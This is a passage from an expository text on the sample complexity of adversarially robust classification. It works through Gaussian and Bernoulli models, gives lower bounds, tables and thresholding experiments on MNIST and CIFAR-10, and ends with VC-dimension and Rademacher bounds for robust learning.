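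With one sample, the attack on the noise is ten times as large as the signal, although the random error is only a quarter of it. More samples shrink η, and the attack on it drops below the signal when 0.8·εσ/√n is less than 1, which means

n > 0.64·ε²σ²

Since σ² = c²√d, the number of samples the average needs to become robust grows in proportion to ε²√d, while standard learning needs one sample whatever the dimension. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues later proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra samples don't need labels.

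The same argument works for any θ, not just the all-ones vector. Since ‖w‖₁ is never more than √d·‖w‖₂, the average is robust, up to small random errors, once n exceeds ε²σ²/(1 − ε²). Schmidt and colleagues' own theorem covers noise levels up to d^(1/4)/32 and guarantees a robust error of at most 1% from 64ε²√d samples, for budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Below that range a single sample is enough, because the budget is too small for an adversary to exploit the noise.

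### Why no learner can do much better

The average might just be a poor learner, so Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm, meaning any rule that takes n samples and returns a classifier. The classifier can be nonlinear, and the algorithm can use unlimited computing time.

In the lower-bound proof, the unknown vector θ is drawn from N(0, I), so its length is close to √d in high dimensions. The proof then bounds the robust error, averaged over θ, from below. If the average is high, the error must be high for at least some θ, so no learner can be robust for all of them.

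The normal distribution makes it easy to calculate what the samples reveal about θ. Write z for the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, the same vector as w above. Given the samples, θ again has a normal distribution, with mean

μ = z·n/(σ² + n)

and variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate. The factor n/(σ² + n) pulls the noisy average towards zero. With σ = 50 and four samples, the coordinates of z have a typical size of 25 and the factor is 1/626, so the coordinates of μ have a typical size of only 0.04. The true coordinates have a typical size of 1, so four samples reveal almost nothing about any one of them.

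A fresh input with label +1 equals θ plus new noise. Given the samples but not θ, it is normally distributed with mean μ and a variance slightly above σ². A fresh input with label −1 has mean −μ and the same variance.

Suppose that no coordinate of μ is larger than ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract μ from every positive input and add μ to every negative one, which gives both classes the same normal distribution P₀, centred at the origin. If a classifier answers −1 on a set of inputs A₋ and +1 on the remaining inputs A₊, it misclassifies attacked positive inputs with probability P₀(A₋) and attacked negative inputs with probability P₀(A₊). These probabilities add up to 1, and each class makes up half of all inputs, so the robust error is at least 1/2.

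The remaining step is to work out how often every coordinate of μ is within the budget. Averaged over θ and the samples, each coordinate of μ is normal with variance n/(σ² + n). Therefore

expected robust error ≥ ½·Pr[ √(n/(σ² + n))·‖v‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where v is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and ‖v‖∞ is the largest of them in size. This maximum grows very slowly with d. With probability at least 1 − 1/d it is no more than 2√(2 log d), where log is the natural logarithm. The expected robust error is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/d) whenever

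n ≤ ε²σ² / (8 log d)

With σ² = c²√d, this is of order ε²√d/log d, which matches the number of samples the average needs up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

No lower bound on robust error that holds for all learners can exceed one half, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half of the inputs under any attack. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that a classifier with high standard accuracy must have robust error above one half when training data are scarce, but they leave the question open.

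### One perturbation for every learner

The adversary in this proof is weaker than the definition of robust error allows. It subtracts the same vector μ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one. It computes μ from the training samples, without access to the classifier, so the same perturbation defeats every learner trained on those samples, from a simple average to a deep network.

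Attacks also transfer between real networks, which tend to make related mistakes. In the Gaussian model, the perturbation transfers even if the classifiers share only their training data, because it removes all the evidence about the label that a classifier could learn to use from that data.

With four samples in 100 million dimensions, the coordinates of the vector μ have a typical size of 0.04, so its length is about 400, or eight times the noise σ. Without an attack, the error is practically zero. But the largest coordinate of μ is typically about 0.23, so an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.25 can erase the whole vector. The evidence is strong only when summed over a huge number of coordinates that each contribute very little, and the adversary can change all of them at once.

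Schmidt and colleagues point out that moving the class centre from θ to θ − μ at test time has the same effect as this attack on individual inputs. Their lower bound therefore also applies to a slight change in the test distribution, if an adversary who knows the training data chooses that change.

### The gap in 100 million dimensions

To see how large the gap is at a given dimension, let θ be all ones and ε = 1/4. The average size of the coordinates of w is E|1 + (σ/√n)g|, with g now a single standard normal number, and ‖w‖₁ is d times this average. The robust error of w falls below one half when

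ε·E|1 + (σ/√n)g| < 1

which here means that the average size has to be below 4. With d = 10⁸ and σ = 50, so that c = 1/2, this happens at about 104 samples. (This σ is larger than Schmidt and colleagues' theorem for the average allows, but the exact formulas show that one sample still gives excellent standard accuracy.)

The next table compares the average with two limits on what any learner can achieve. The third column gives the exact minimum error, from a formula that Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived for the same problem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. The last column gives the lower bound from the proof above, before the proof's last simplifying step.

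| Samples | Robust error of the average | Lowest possible robust error | Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 48% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 40 | 100% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 100 | 75% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 110 | 12% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 120 | 0.2% | practically 0% | 0% |

The two limits are averaged over a normally distributed θ, while the column for the average assumes θ is all ones. This makes little difference, because the average also becomes robust at about 104 samples for a typical normally distributed θ.

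Up to about 90 samples, the sample-average classifier gets practically every attacked input wrong, which is worse than always giving the same answer. Its error on unattacked inputs is only 0.003% with a single sample and falls with more. Robust error drops from nearly 100% to under 1% between 90 and 117 samples. The drop is abrupt because in high dimensions the random errors are tiny compared with both the signal and the attack, so the larger of those two determines nearly every prediction.

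The lower bound guarantees failure only up to about four samples. Its simplified form, ε²σ²/(8 log d), is just above 1 here, so it covers only one sample. The simplified form is weaker because it uses 2√(2 log d), about 12, as a bound on the largest of 100 million standard normal numbers, which is typically about 5.8.

Bhagoji and colleagues explain that even the unsimplified bound is loose because it counts only the cases in which the attack makes the two classes indistinguishable. In many other cases the attack leaves a small difference, but the noise σ hides most of it, so the learner still fails often.

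The formula of Bhagoji and colleagues also shows how to beat the average. The best learner starts from μ, sets every coordinate smaller than ε to zero and shrinks the others by ε. It uses the result as its weight vector, which then contains only the signal that the adversary cannot cancel. This learner reaches 1% robust error at about 37 samples, a third of what the average needs. So in this example, robustness requires roughly 37 samples instead of one.

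For very large d, the formula implies that the best learner needs about ε²σ²/log d samples. The logarithm in the lower bound therefore cannot be removed when θ is normally distributed, and the average needs more data than the best learner by a factor that grows slowly with the dimension.

### The same gap at the size of real images

The gap is much smaller at dimensions closer to those of real images. With d = 10⁴ and σ = 5, the constant c is again 1/2 and one sample still gives a standard error below 0.01%. At ε = 1/4, the robust error of the sample average is about 53% with one sample, 7% with two, 0.5% with three and 0.03% with four. The lower bound gives no guarantee here, even for a single sample.

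At CIFAR-10's dimension of 3,072 and with c = 1/2, σ is about 3.7, and two samples give a robust error of about 1%. Real networks have far higher robust error after training on 50,000 images, so the gap in this model at this dimension doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 is hard.

The theorem describes how the number of samples grows as d increases and σ increases with it. A photograph has a fixed d, so the constants matter more than the growth rate, and they can hide the gap even at very high dimensions. At σ = d^(1/4)/32, the largest noise that Schmidt and colleagues' theorem for the average allows, a classifier trained on a single sample is robust at ε = 1/4 until d exceeds about 600 million. Yet at d = 10⁸ the theorem gives 64ε²√d = 40,000 samples, while a more detailed version in their appendix gives eight. The theorem shows only that this many samples are enough, so inserting the size of an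 image into ε²√d doesn't give the number of images a network needs.

Carmon and colleagues generalise the model by setting σ² = √(n₀d), so that standard learning takes n₀ samples instead of one. Averaging then needs at most 4ε²√(n₀d) samples to learn a robust classifier, and no learner succeeds with fewer than ε²√(n₀d)/(8 log d). Robust learning therefore needs about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many samples as standard learning, a factor that is large only if d is much larger than n₀/ε⁴.

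For d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, this condition requires n₀ to be much smaller than 12. The model would therefore predict a gap at CIFAR-10's dimension only for tasks learnable from a few images, and no one trains an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch on so few. The theory agrees with the subset experiments on the direction of the gap but doesn't explain its size.

These calculations depend on the scale of ε. In the model, ε is relative to the distance of each class centre from the origin, which is about 1 per coordinate. CIFAR-10's budget of 8/255 is relative to the range of pixel values and has no direct counterpart in the model. If the adversary could close most of the difference between the classes, robust learning would take more samples. At d = 3,072, c = 1/2 and ε = 0.9, the average needs about 18 samples before its robust error falls below one half. But with that budget even a classifier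 that knew θ would fail on about 7% of attacked inputs, so a lack of data would explain only part of the difficulty.

Schmidt and colleagues regard the simplicity of the model as a strength because their main result is a lower bound, which carries over to more complicated tasks that contain the Gaussian one. The analysis also proves that a learner can have excellent standard accuracy and still be vulnerable, without any flaw in its architecture or training method. That conclusion doesn't depend on the constants, but a claim about a particular image dataset would, and it would also need evidence that the dataset resembles the model.

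Dan and colleagues criticise the setting as narrow because it assumes low noise and well-separated classes, and the lower bound relies on the normal distribution for θ. They also show that the average can remain worse than the best robust classifier however many samples it uses. The average converges to θ, which is the best weight vector for clean inputs. But if the coordinates of θ differ in size, the best robust classifier gives less weight to the small ones, which the adversary can erase. This problem doesn't arise in the all-ones example because the adversary reduces every coordinate equally. Later work extends the analysis to other noise levels and distributions.

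### Ways round the bound

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why real images might be easier than the lower bound suggests. One is that the noise σ may be much smaller than d^(1/4). The average needs a number of samples proportional to σ². In 100 million dimensions with ε = 1/4, it needs about 104 samples at σ = 50, about 17 at σ = 20 and two at σ = 5. Below about σ = 4.9, a single sample is enough for a robust classifier, and the gap in sample size between standard and robust learning disappears.

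The other is prior knowledge. The lower bound applies to a learner that must work for most possible values of θ. A learner might instead work only for the values that correspond to real datasets, if its design favours them.

The all-ones example shows how much this could help. If the learner knows that all 100 million coordinates of θ are equal, but not whether they are 1 or −1, it can average the coordinates of a single sample. This reduces the noise from 50 to 0.005 and reveals the sign with near certainty. That one sample gives the ideal weight vector, which an adversary with a budget of 1/4 practically never defeats.

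Weaker knowledge also helps. A learner that knows only that the coordinates come in groups of four equal values can average within each group. This divides the noise variance by four, as having four times as many samples would. The average then needs about 30 samples instead of 117 to reach 1% robust error.

Convolutional networks already have some knowledge of this kind built in, because they reuse each filter across the whole image. Pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, add more. Schmidt and colleagues note the conventional wisdom that a network should have few built-in assumptions, so that it can learn from the data. They suggest that robustness changes this trade-off, and that more prior information could help networks learn robust classifiers from the same number of images.

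But the knowledge has to be correct. If the signs of θ's coordinates vary at random, a learner that assumes they are all equal averages away the signal along with the noise. It would do little better than guessing, even on clean inputs, and more samples would not help.

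## How the data distribution changes the gap

The lower bound for the Gaussian model applies to every learning algorithm, but only on normally distributed data. It can't explain why PGD training reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST and only 47% on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either black or white, so they analysed a second model in which each coordinate takes only two values.

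### Binary inputs and a thresholding step

In the Bernoulli model, θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each coordinate of the input is

xᵢ = yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ, and −yθᵢ with probability 1/2 − τ

The two classes correspond to opposite corners, θ and −θ, of a d-dimensional cube. An input is a copy of its class's corner with each coordinate flipped with probability 1/2 − τ, so somewhat fewer than half are flipped on average. Nakkiran's majority-vote example is the special case where τ = 0.01, every θᵢ is 1, and θ is known in advance. Here the learner has to estimate θ from samples.

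Schmidt and colleagues set τ = c·d^(−1/4), which makes standard learning about as easy as in the Gaussian model. With d = 100 million and τ = 0.01, for example, each coordinate has a mean of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of about 1, the same 1-to-50 ratio as in the Gaussian example with σ = 50. A learner with one sample (x, y) can use the weight vector w = yx. On a new input, the coordinates that add to the correct label's score outnumber the others by 4τ²d = 40,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The error rate is therefore about 0.003%, as in the Gaussian example.

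This linear classifier is very fragile. All its weights are +1 or −1, so an attack with budget ε lowers the score by ε·d, which exceeds 40,000 once ε is above 0.0004. Averaging more samples improves robustness slowly. At ε = 0.005, a quarter of a coordinate's mean, withstanding the attack takes an average of just over 100 samples, as in the Gaussian example.

Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound for every algorithm that returns a linear classifier. If θ is random, ε is below 3τ and γ is between 0 and 1/2, the expected robust error is at least 1/2 − γ whenever

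n ≤ c₂·ε²γ²d / log(d/γ)

At a fixed ε, the bound grows faster with d than the √d of the Gaussian model, but linear classifiers can only withstand small budgets here. Even θ, the best weight vector, fails once ε exceeds 2τ, and no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6 at budgets above 3τ. Since τ shrinks as d^(−1/4), the largest useful ε² is of order 1/√d, and at that budget the bound is of order √d/log d. As in the Gaussian model, the bound shows how the sample requirement grows with d, but its constants are too loose to give the number of samples needed. At d = 100 million and τ = 0.01, it doesn't rule out success from a single sample.

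The proof relies on the learner having little information about each coordinate of θ. With τ = 0.01, a majority vote over 100 samples gives the correct sign of a coordinate only about 58% of the time.

A nonlinear classifier can be robust without more information about θ by first rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1, as in Nakkiran's construction. With this rounding, the single-sample classifier has the same error under attack as on clean inputs for any ε below 1, so one sample is enough for robustness. That limit on ε is fifty times the budget that the best linear classifier can withstand in the example.

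Rounding wouldn't help in the Gaussian model because coordinates can fall arbitrarily close to zero. At σ = 50 and ε = 1/4, about 400,000 of the 100 million coordinates are close enough to zero for the adversary to change their sign. The correct label wins the vote by only about 25,000, so the adversary can easily reverse the result. The two models are equally hard for a standard learner, but their robust sample complexity differs by a factor of about √d. A task's standard sample complexity therefore isn't enough to predict its robust sample complexity.

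### Fixed thresholds on MNIST

To test whether this carries over to real images, Schmidt and colleagues repeated their MNIST subset experiments with a different first layer. They replaced its trainable filters with two fixed functions of each pixel value x:

max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε))

An attack with ε = 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which leaves both outputs at zero. It can lower an ink pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7, which still gives a first output of 0.4. The later layers can therefore always distinguish ink from blank paper.

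With the fixed thresholding layer, the networks needed far fewer images to reach good robust accuracy. At a moderate perturbation budget of 0.1, adding the layer brought robustness close to the best published results with no other change to the network or its training. The original network could have learned these filters itself, so fixing them only reduced its capacity. The benefit came from building in a correct assumption about the data, which is one way around the Gaussian lower bound.

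PGD gets no gradient from a pixel below the threshold. This doesn't matter when the test budget is no larger than the threshold, because such a pixel can't affect the output. At larger test budgets, PGD may miss useful changes and overstate robustness.

The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread over the whole range. This result agrees with the theory, but it shows only that one particular assumption doesn't suit photographs.

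Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that thresholding explains many of the successful defences on MNIST. The robust network of Mądry and colleagues fits this conjecture, since its first layer learned three thresholds. High robust accuracy on MNIST may therefore show only that a method exploits the nearly binary pixels, and several early defences were tested mainly on MNIST. Xiong and colleagues also list the data distribution among the properties that determine how many samples robust learning needs.

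### Extra difficulty or a weaker signal

Part of the gap may arise because an attack makes the classes look more alike. Dan and colleagues separate this effect from any additional difficulty of learning. They consider two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ with any covariance Σ, and any attack whose allowed perturbations form a symmetric convex set, such as an ℓ∞ box.

Without an attack, what matters is the standard signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the class centres measured in units of the noise. An adversary can move the centres towards each other, to μ − z and −μ + z, with any z inside the budget. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio s is the smallest distance that remains. If the noise is independent with variance 1,

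s = 2·min over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of ‖μ − z‖₂

and the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−s/2).

Two problems with the same standard ratio can have very different values of s. Suppose d = 10,000 and an ℓ∞ adversary has a budget of 0.06. If μ is 0.06 in every coordinate, its length is 6 and the adversary can cancel all of it, so no classifier does better than chance. If μ is 6 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere, its length is also 6, but the adversary can only reduce it to 5.94, and the best robust error is about one in a billion.

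Dan and colleagues then study the excess error, which is a classifier's robust error minus the lowest possible one. They give an efficient learner whose excess error is at most of order

e^(−s²/8) · s · d/n

provided that s stays above some positive constant. The learner estimates μ and Σ from the samples, subtracts the z that brings the estimated centres closest together, and uses the remainder as its signal. They also prove that no learner can guarantee much less than e^(−s²/8)·d/n, up to lower-order terms in the exponent.

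The lower bound uses the fact that the adversary may shift every input of one class by −z and every input of the other by +z. The robust error on the original classes is therefore at least the standard error on the shifted ones. This makes robust learning with adversarial ratio s at least as hard as standard learning with ratio s, and the upper bound shows that it is hardly any harder. In this model, nearly the whole gap between robust and standard learning comes from the weaker signal.

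The next table shows the effect for an ℓ2 adversary when μ has length 4. The last column is exp(4ε − ε²/2), the factor by which the attack raises the excess error at a given n, ignoring smaller terms. To undo that increase, n must grow by the same factor.

| Budget ε | Adversarial ratio s | Lowest possible robust error | Increase in excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.003% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 0.009% | 2.6 |
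| 1 | 6 | 0.13% | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3% | about 400 |
| 3 | 2 | 16% | about 1,800 |

The increase depends mainly on the product of ε and the length of μ. If that product stays bounded, the increase is at most a constant factor. If the product grows like log d, the increase can be a power of d, and if it grows like d, the increase can be exponential in d.

An adversary raises the lowest possible error as well as the excess error. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) point out in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that the excess error is roughly the lowest possible error multiplied by d/n, with or without an adversary. Coming within, say, 10% of the lowest possible error therefore takes about the same number of samples in both cases.

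The results of Dan and colleagues and of Schmidt and colleagues are compatible because they concern different stages of learning. Dan and colleagues' learner has to invert an estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer samples than dimensions, and their rates apply as the number of samples grows large. In 100 million dimensions, the √d gap appears in the first hundred or so samples, long before those rates apply.

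Dan and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 50 dimensions and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, comparing their learner with the simple average. In the hardest case, one coordinate of μ was 0.6 and the other 49 were 0.1, so the adversary could erase those 49. With unlimited data, the simple average has a robust error of about 37%, while the best classifier has an error of 31%. Their learner's error approaches 31%.

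### Separated classes

If some classifier makes no errors even under attack, the lowest possible error is zero and the comparison of Dan and colleagues no longer applies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study this case for linear classifiers, assuming that at least one has zero robust error at budget ε.

Their benchmark for standard learning is the maximum-margin classifier, which chooses the flat boundary farthest from the nearest training points. Let ρ be the diameter of the data divided by the margin, both measured in the ℓ2 norm. The expected standard error of this classifier is at most of order ρ²/n, whatever the dimension. For robust learning they prove that for any ρ above 20 and every learning algorithm, there is a separated distribution with a ratio of at most ρ on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. The result holds for every ℓp norm with p > 1, including ℓ∞.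 (It is only meaningful once n is at least of order d, since an error rate can't exceed one.)

A two-dimensional example shows what the extra samples are for. Suppose positive points have a height of at least 1, negative points have a height of at most −1, and both classes spread over horizontal positions from −10 to 10. If the adversary can move a point by a distance of up to 1, the only robust boundary is the horizontal line at height zero. A line that rises from −0.5 on the left to 0.5 on the right still classifies every clean point correctly, but an attack can make it misclassify positive points near the right end whose height is below about 1.5. To rule out this tilt, the learner needs points that are near both an end and the edge of their class. In d dimensions a boundary can tilt in d − 1 independent directions, and the learner needs such points for each of them.

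The construction needs an adversary whose budget covers the entire space between the classes. If some space remains, robust learning becomes much easier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the robust margin as the ℓ2 distance between the boundary and the nearest perturbed point. They analyse an adversarial version of the perceptron that goes through the n training examples once. For each example, it computes the worst perturbation against the current weights. If the weights misclassify the perturbed example, it multiplies that example by its label and adds the result to the weights. The expected robust error is at most of order ρ′²/n, where ρ′ is the diameter of the perturbed data divided by the robust margin.

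This bound doesn't explicitly depend on d, so the gap that grows with the dimension disappears for well-separated classes. But under ℓ∞ attacks the diameter can grow with the dimension, because a box that allows each coordinate to change by ε has an ℓ2 diameter of 2ε√d. The bound is then independent of the dimension only if the robust margin grows in proportion to the diameter.

The gap in the lower bound can also be small at realistic sizes. Since ρ must exceed 20, ρ² is more than 400, so for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions d/ρ² is below 8, not counting the unknown constants.

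Bhattacharjee and colleagues motivate their assumption with evidence that many real tasks have well-separated classes, but their theorems need the stronger condition that a flat boundary can separate the classes. Images of cats and ships can be far apart in pixel space without any such boundary between them, and no linear classifier comes close to separating CIFAR-10. The researchers extend their upper bound to kernel classifiers, which draw a flat boundary after transforming the input, but leave the lower bound for that case open. According to Xiong and colleagues, there is also no standard way to measure the separation of a real dataset, so it is hard to check which result applies.

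### When more data widens the gap or hurts

More samples lower the error under attack in all of these models. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) instead study how more data affects a robust model's performance on clean inputs.

Both start from Gaussian classes in which feature j has mean yμⱼ, with μⱼ at least zero. The loss on an example is −y⟨w, x⟩, so a model does better the higher its score for the correct label, and each weight has to stay between −W and W. The best weights then have a simple form. Let aⱼ be the average of yxⱼ over the training set. Standard training gives feature j the weight W or −W, depending on the sign of aⱼ. Adversarial training maximises

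wⱼaⱼ − ε|wⱼ|

which gives the same weight if |aⱼ| is larger than ε and zero otherwise. In other words, a robust model ignores every feature that looks weaker than the budget.

The next table gives the average clean score per feature for μ = 1, noise σ = 2 and W = 1, values that both papers use in their plots. A model with the right weight on every feature scores 1.

| Training examples | Standard | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 0.9 | Robust, ε = 1.1 |
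|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

When ε is below μ, the gap between the standard and robust models first widens and later closes. The standard model only has to learn that the feature's mean is positive, which takes few samples. The robust model has to learn that the mean is above ε, and if ε is 0.9 that takes many more. Chen and colleagues prove that for equal features the gap keeps growing at least until n reaches

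max{3/2, 2·log(1/(1 − ε/μ))}·(σ/μ)²

or about 18 examples at ε = 0.9. It shrinks once n is large enough. As ε approaches μ, the point at which it starts to shrink moves out without limit. They find the same pattern, apart from small oscillations, in a Bernoulli model.

When ε is above μ, the gap never closes, and more data eventually lowers the robust model's own accuracy. With few examples, the feature's sample average sometimes exceeds ε by chance, and the model uses the feature. With many examples, the average is almost always below ε, so the model stops using the feature because it is too weak to survive the attack. This is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues described, but here it appears gradually as the sample grows.

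Min and colleagues report a third regime, with ε slightly below μ, in which the clean loss falls, rises and then falls again as data are added. This doesn't follow from their definitions. If ε is below μ, more data makes the average more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the clean loss can only fall, as in the ε = 0.9 column. The published formulas seem to contain an error. For ε above μ, Chen and colleagues give a limiting gap of 2μ per feature at W = 1, which would require a weight of −1 on every feature. A weight of zero has a lower adversarial loss and gives a gap of μ. With this correction, the limiting gap of Chen and colleagues is halved and their gap still rises and then falls, but the third regime of Min and colleagues disappears.

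The linear loss also exaggerates the harm, because it measures the size of the score rather than the number of mistakes. If there were 10,000 features like the one in the last column, the robust model would still use about 230 of them after 1,600 examples, enough to classify practically every clean input correctly. It would drop them all only with several times more data.

Min and colleagues therefore also analyse a small problem in which they count mistakes. At each of N positions along a line, there is one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The classifier is a step function that labels points above it positive and points below it negative. Among equally good functions, the learner picks the one closest to zero. When ε is more than 2μ, seeing the positive point at some position forces the function below the negative point there, so the classifier gets that point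 wrong. With N = 10, the expected clean error is zero with no data, 33% after 10 examples and almost 50% after 50.

More data always hurts in that case, but this depends on the starting point. The function that is zero everywhere is the perfect classifier, so the learner has nothing to gain from data. The adversary is also strong enough to make the two classes indistinguishable, so no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 50%.

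Outside these models, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line with one normally distributed input variable. They measured the gap as the clean error of the robust fit minus that of the standard fit. It grew from 1 to 20 examples, even at ε = 0.05. It started far below zero because a standard fit to a single point can be very inaccurate, and robust training stabilises it. With whole-number inputs averaging 6, the gap shrank for ε up to 6 and grew for larger values. Min and colleagues report similar effects for support vector machines, linear regression and Gaussian classes, with error in the last case measured as the share of examples misclassified.

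None of these experiments used images or neural networks, though Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including those of Tsipras and colleagues, as a sign that adversarial training on more data can lower clean accuracy. The finding concerns clean inputs, so it is compatible with the subset experiments on SVHN, where robust accuracy kept rising with more images.

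## Bounds for general model classes, and the cost of computation

The results so far assume a particular kind of data, such as two Gaussian classes, and concern how many samples a learner needs for it. Learning theorists more often start from a class of classifiers and look for a number of samples that is enough for every data distribution. Such a guarantee holds whether or not photographs resemble a simple model, but the number of samples must be enough for even the hardest distribution.

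### VC dimension under attack

Without an adversary, the number of samples a learner needs in the worst case grows in proportion to the VC dimension of its model class, according to the review of learning theory in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extend this theory to attacks at test time. They give each classifier a third output, "always wrong", at every input from which the adversary can reach both answers. A linear classifier then has a strip of wrong answers along its boundary. The adversarial VC dimension D is the largest number of labelled examples on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. With probability 1 − δ, a learner that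 minimises robust error on the training set comes within α of the best robust error in the class after at most

C·(D log(D/α) + log(1/δ)) / α²

samples, where C is a constant.

Linear classifiers with d inputs have a standard VC dimension of d + 1. Cullina and colleagues prove that D is also d + 1 for any ℓp budget with p ≥ 1, which answers a question Schmidt and colleagues had left open.

A short argument shows why D can't be larger. Take any d + 2 labelled examples and a linear classifier, with its weights scaled so that the attack lowers every score by exactly ε. Let sᵢ be the classifier's score on example i, multiplied by the label. The classifier is robustly right on that example exactly when sᵢ > ε. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, so there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, with

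c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … = 0

for every linear classifier. If the cᵢ add up to less than zero, reverse all their signs. Now look for a classifier that is robustly right on the examples with positive cᵢ and wrong on those with negative cᵢ. For such a classifier the sum above would be greater than ε(c₁ + c₂ + …), which is at least zero, so it couldn't equal zero. No linear classifier produces this pattern, whatever the budget.

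In the worst case, then, robust learning with linear classifiers has the same guarantee as standard learning. This isn't true of every class, and Cullina and colleagues construct examples in which the adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the standard one. An adversary can make learning easier, for example, when it can move any input anywhere. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can then be robust, so if some classifier makes no robust errors, one labeled example is enough to identify it.

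### Worst cases and easy distributions

The result for linear classifiers is consistent with the Gaussian lower bound, in which robust learning needs many more samples than standard learning. The bound of Cullina and colleagues has to cover the hardest distribution, while the Gaussian model is a single family that is very easy to learn without an adversary. An attack can make such an easy problem much harder and still leave it far easier than the worst case. In the example with 100 million dimensions, standard learning took one sample and the best robust learner about 37, while the worst-case bound is of order 100 million samples for both.

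*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) therefore points out that the VC result doesn't explain why robustness generalises so poorly in experiments. The bound is also far too loose to apply to real datasets. With C = 1, it requires over 3 million examples for a linear classifier on inputs of CIFAR-10's dimension to come within ten percentage points of the best robust error, with or without an attack.

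### Learners that leave the class

For other classes the bound can depend on how many options the adversary has. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, study adversaries with at most k possible perturbations of each input. For a class with standard VC dimension V, their bound is of order

(V·k log k + log(1/δ)) / α²

Digital images technically fit this setting because their pixels take whole-number values. At ε = 8, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values under attack, so k is about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, and the bound is useless.

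Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, reduce the dependence on k to roughly log k, which is about 8,700 for these images. They also give a bound that doesn't depend on k, so it covers infinitely many perturbations. But their learner may return a classifier from outside the model class, which is called improper learning, and they prove that for some classes no learner restricted to the class works.

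The counterexample starts with 3m inputs, all with label +1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that labels a single point in each of their perturbation sets −1 and every other point +1. The adversary can therefore make that classifier err on exactly those m inputs. No two classifiers label the same point −1, so no pair of points can receive all four labellings, and the VC dimension is at most 1.

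Now suppose the data come from only 2m of the 3m inputs. The classifier whose weak spots all lie near the other m inputs is perfectly robust. A learner with m samples has seen at most half of the 2m inputs and can't tell which of the unseen inputs are among them. Since it has to pick a classifier with m weak spots, its expected robust error, averaged over the possible choices of the 2m inputs, is at least 1/4. By combining such classes for every m, Montasser and colleagues obtain a single class, still with VC dimension 1, that no learner restricted to the class can learn robustly from any number of samples.

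The original problem is easy if the learner can output a classifier outside the class. A majority vote of any three of the classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. The general learner of Montasser and colleagues also takes a vote. It finds robust classifiers for many small subsets of the training set, using boosting to focus on perturbed inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. It combines these classifiers until their vote is robust on the whole training set. The vote generalises because a fairly small number of training examples determines it.

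If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, this learner needs a number of samples of order

(V·V*/α)·log(V·V*/α) + (1/α)·log(1/δ)

Here V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. It is always below 2^(V+1), so with V = 20 it could be as high as 2 million. For linear classifiers V* is proportional to V and the bound grows only as about V², but in general the bound can be exponential in V. Montasser and colleagues left open whether a better learner could avoid the exponential growth.

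They also leave computation time out of their analysis. Their learner must solve a robust training problem on the order of n^V times, or about 10⁴⁷ times for 50,000 examples and V = 10. They suggest that practitioners try ensembles, but it was unknown whether any realistic class of neural networks needs improper learning.

### Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

VC dimension usually grows with the number of parameters, so it gives poor guarantees for large networks. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs, averaged over draws of the labels. If the Rademacher complexity is small, training loss and test loss are close for every function in the class.

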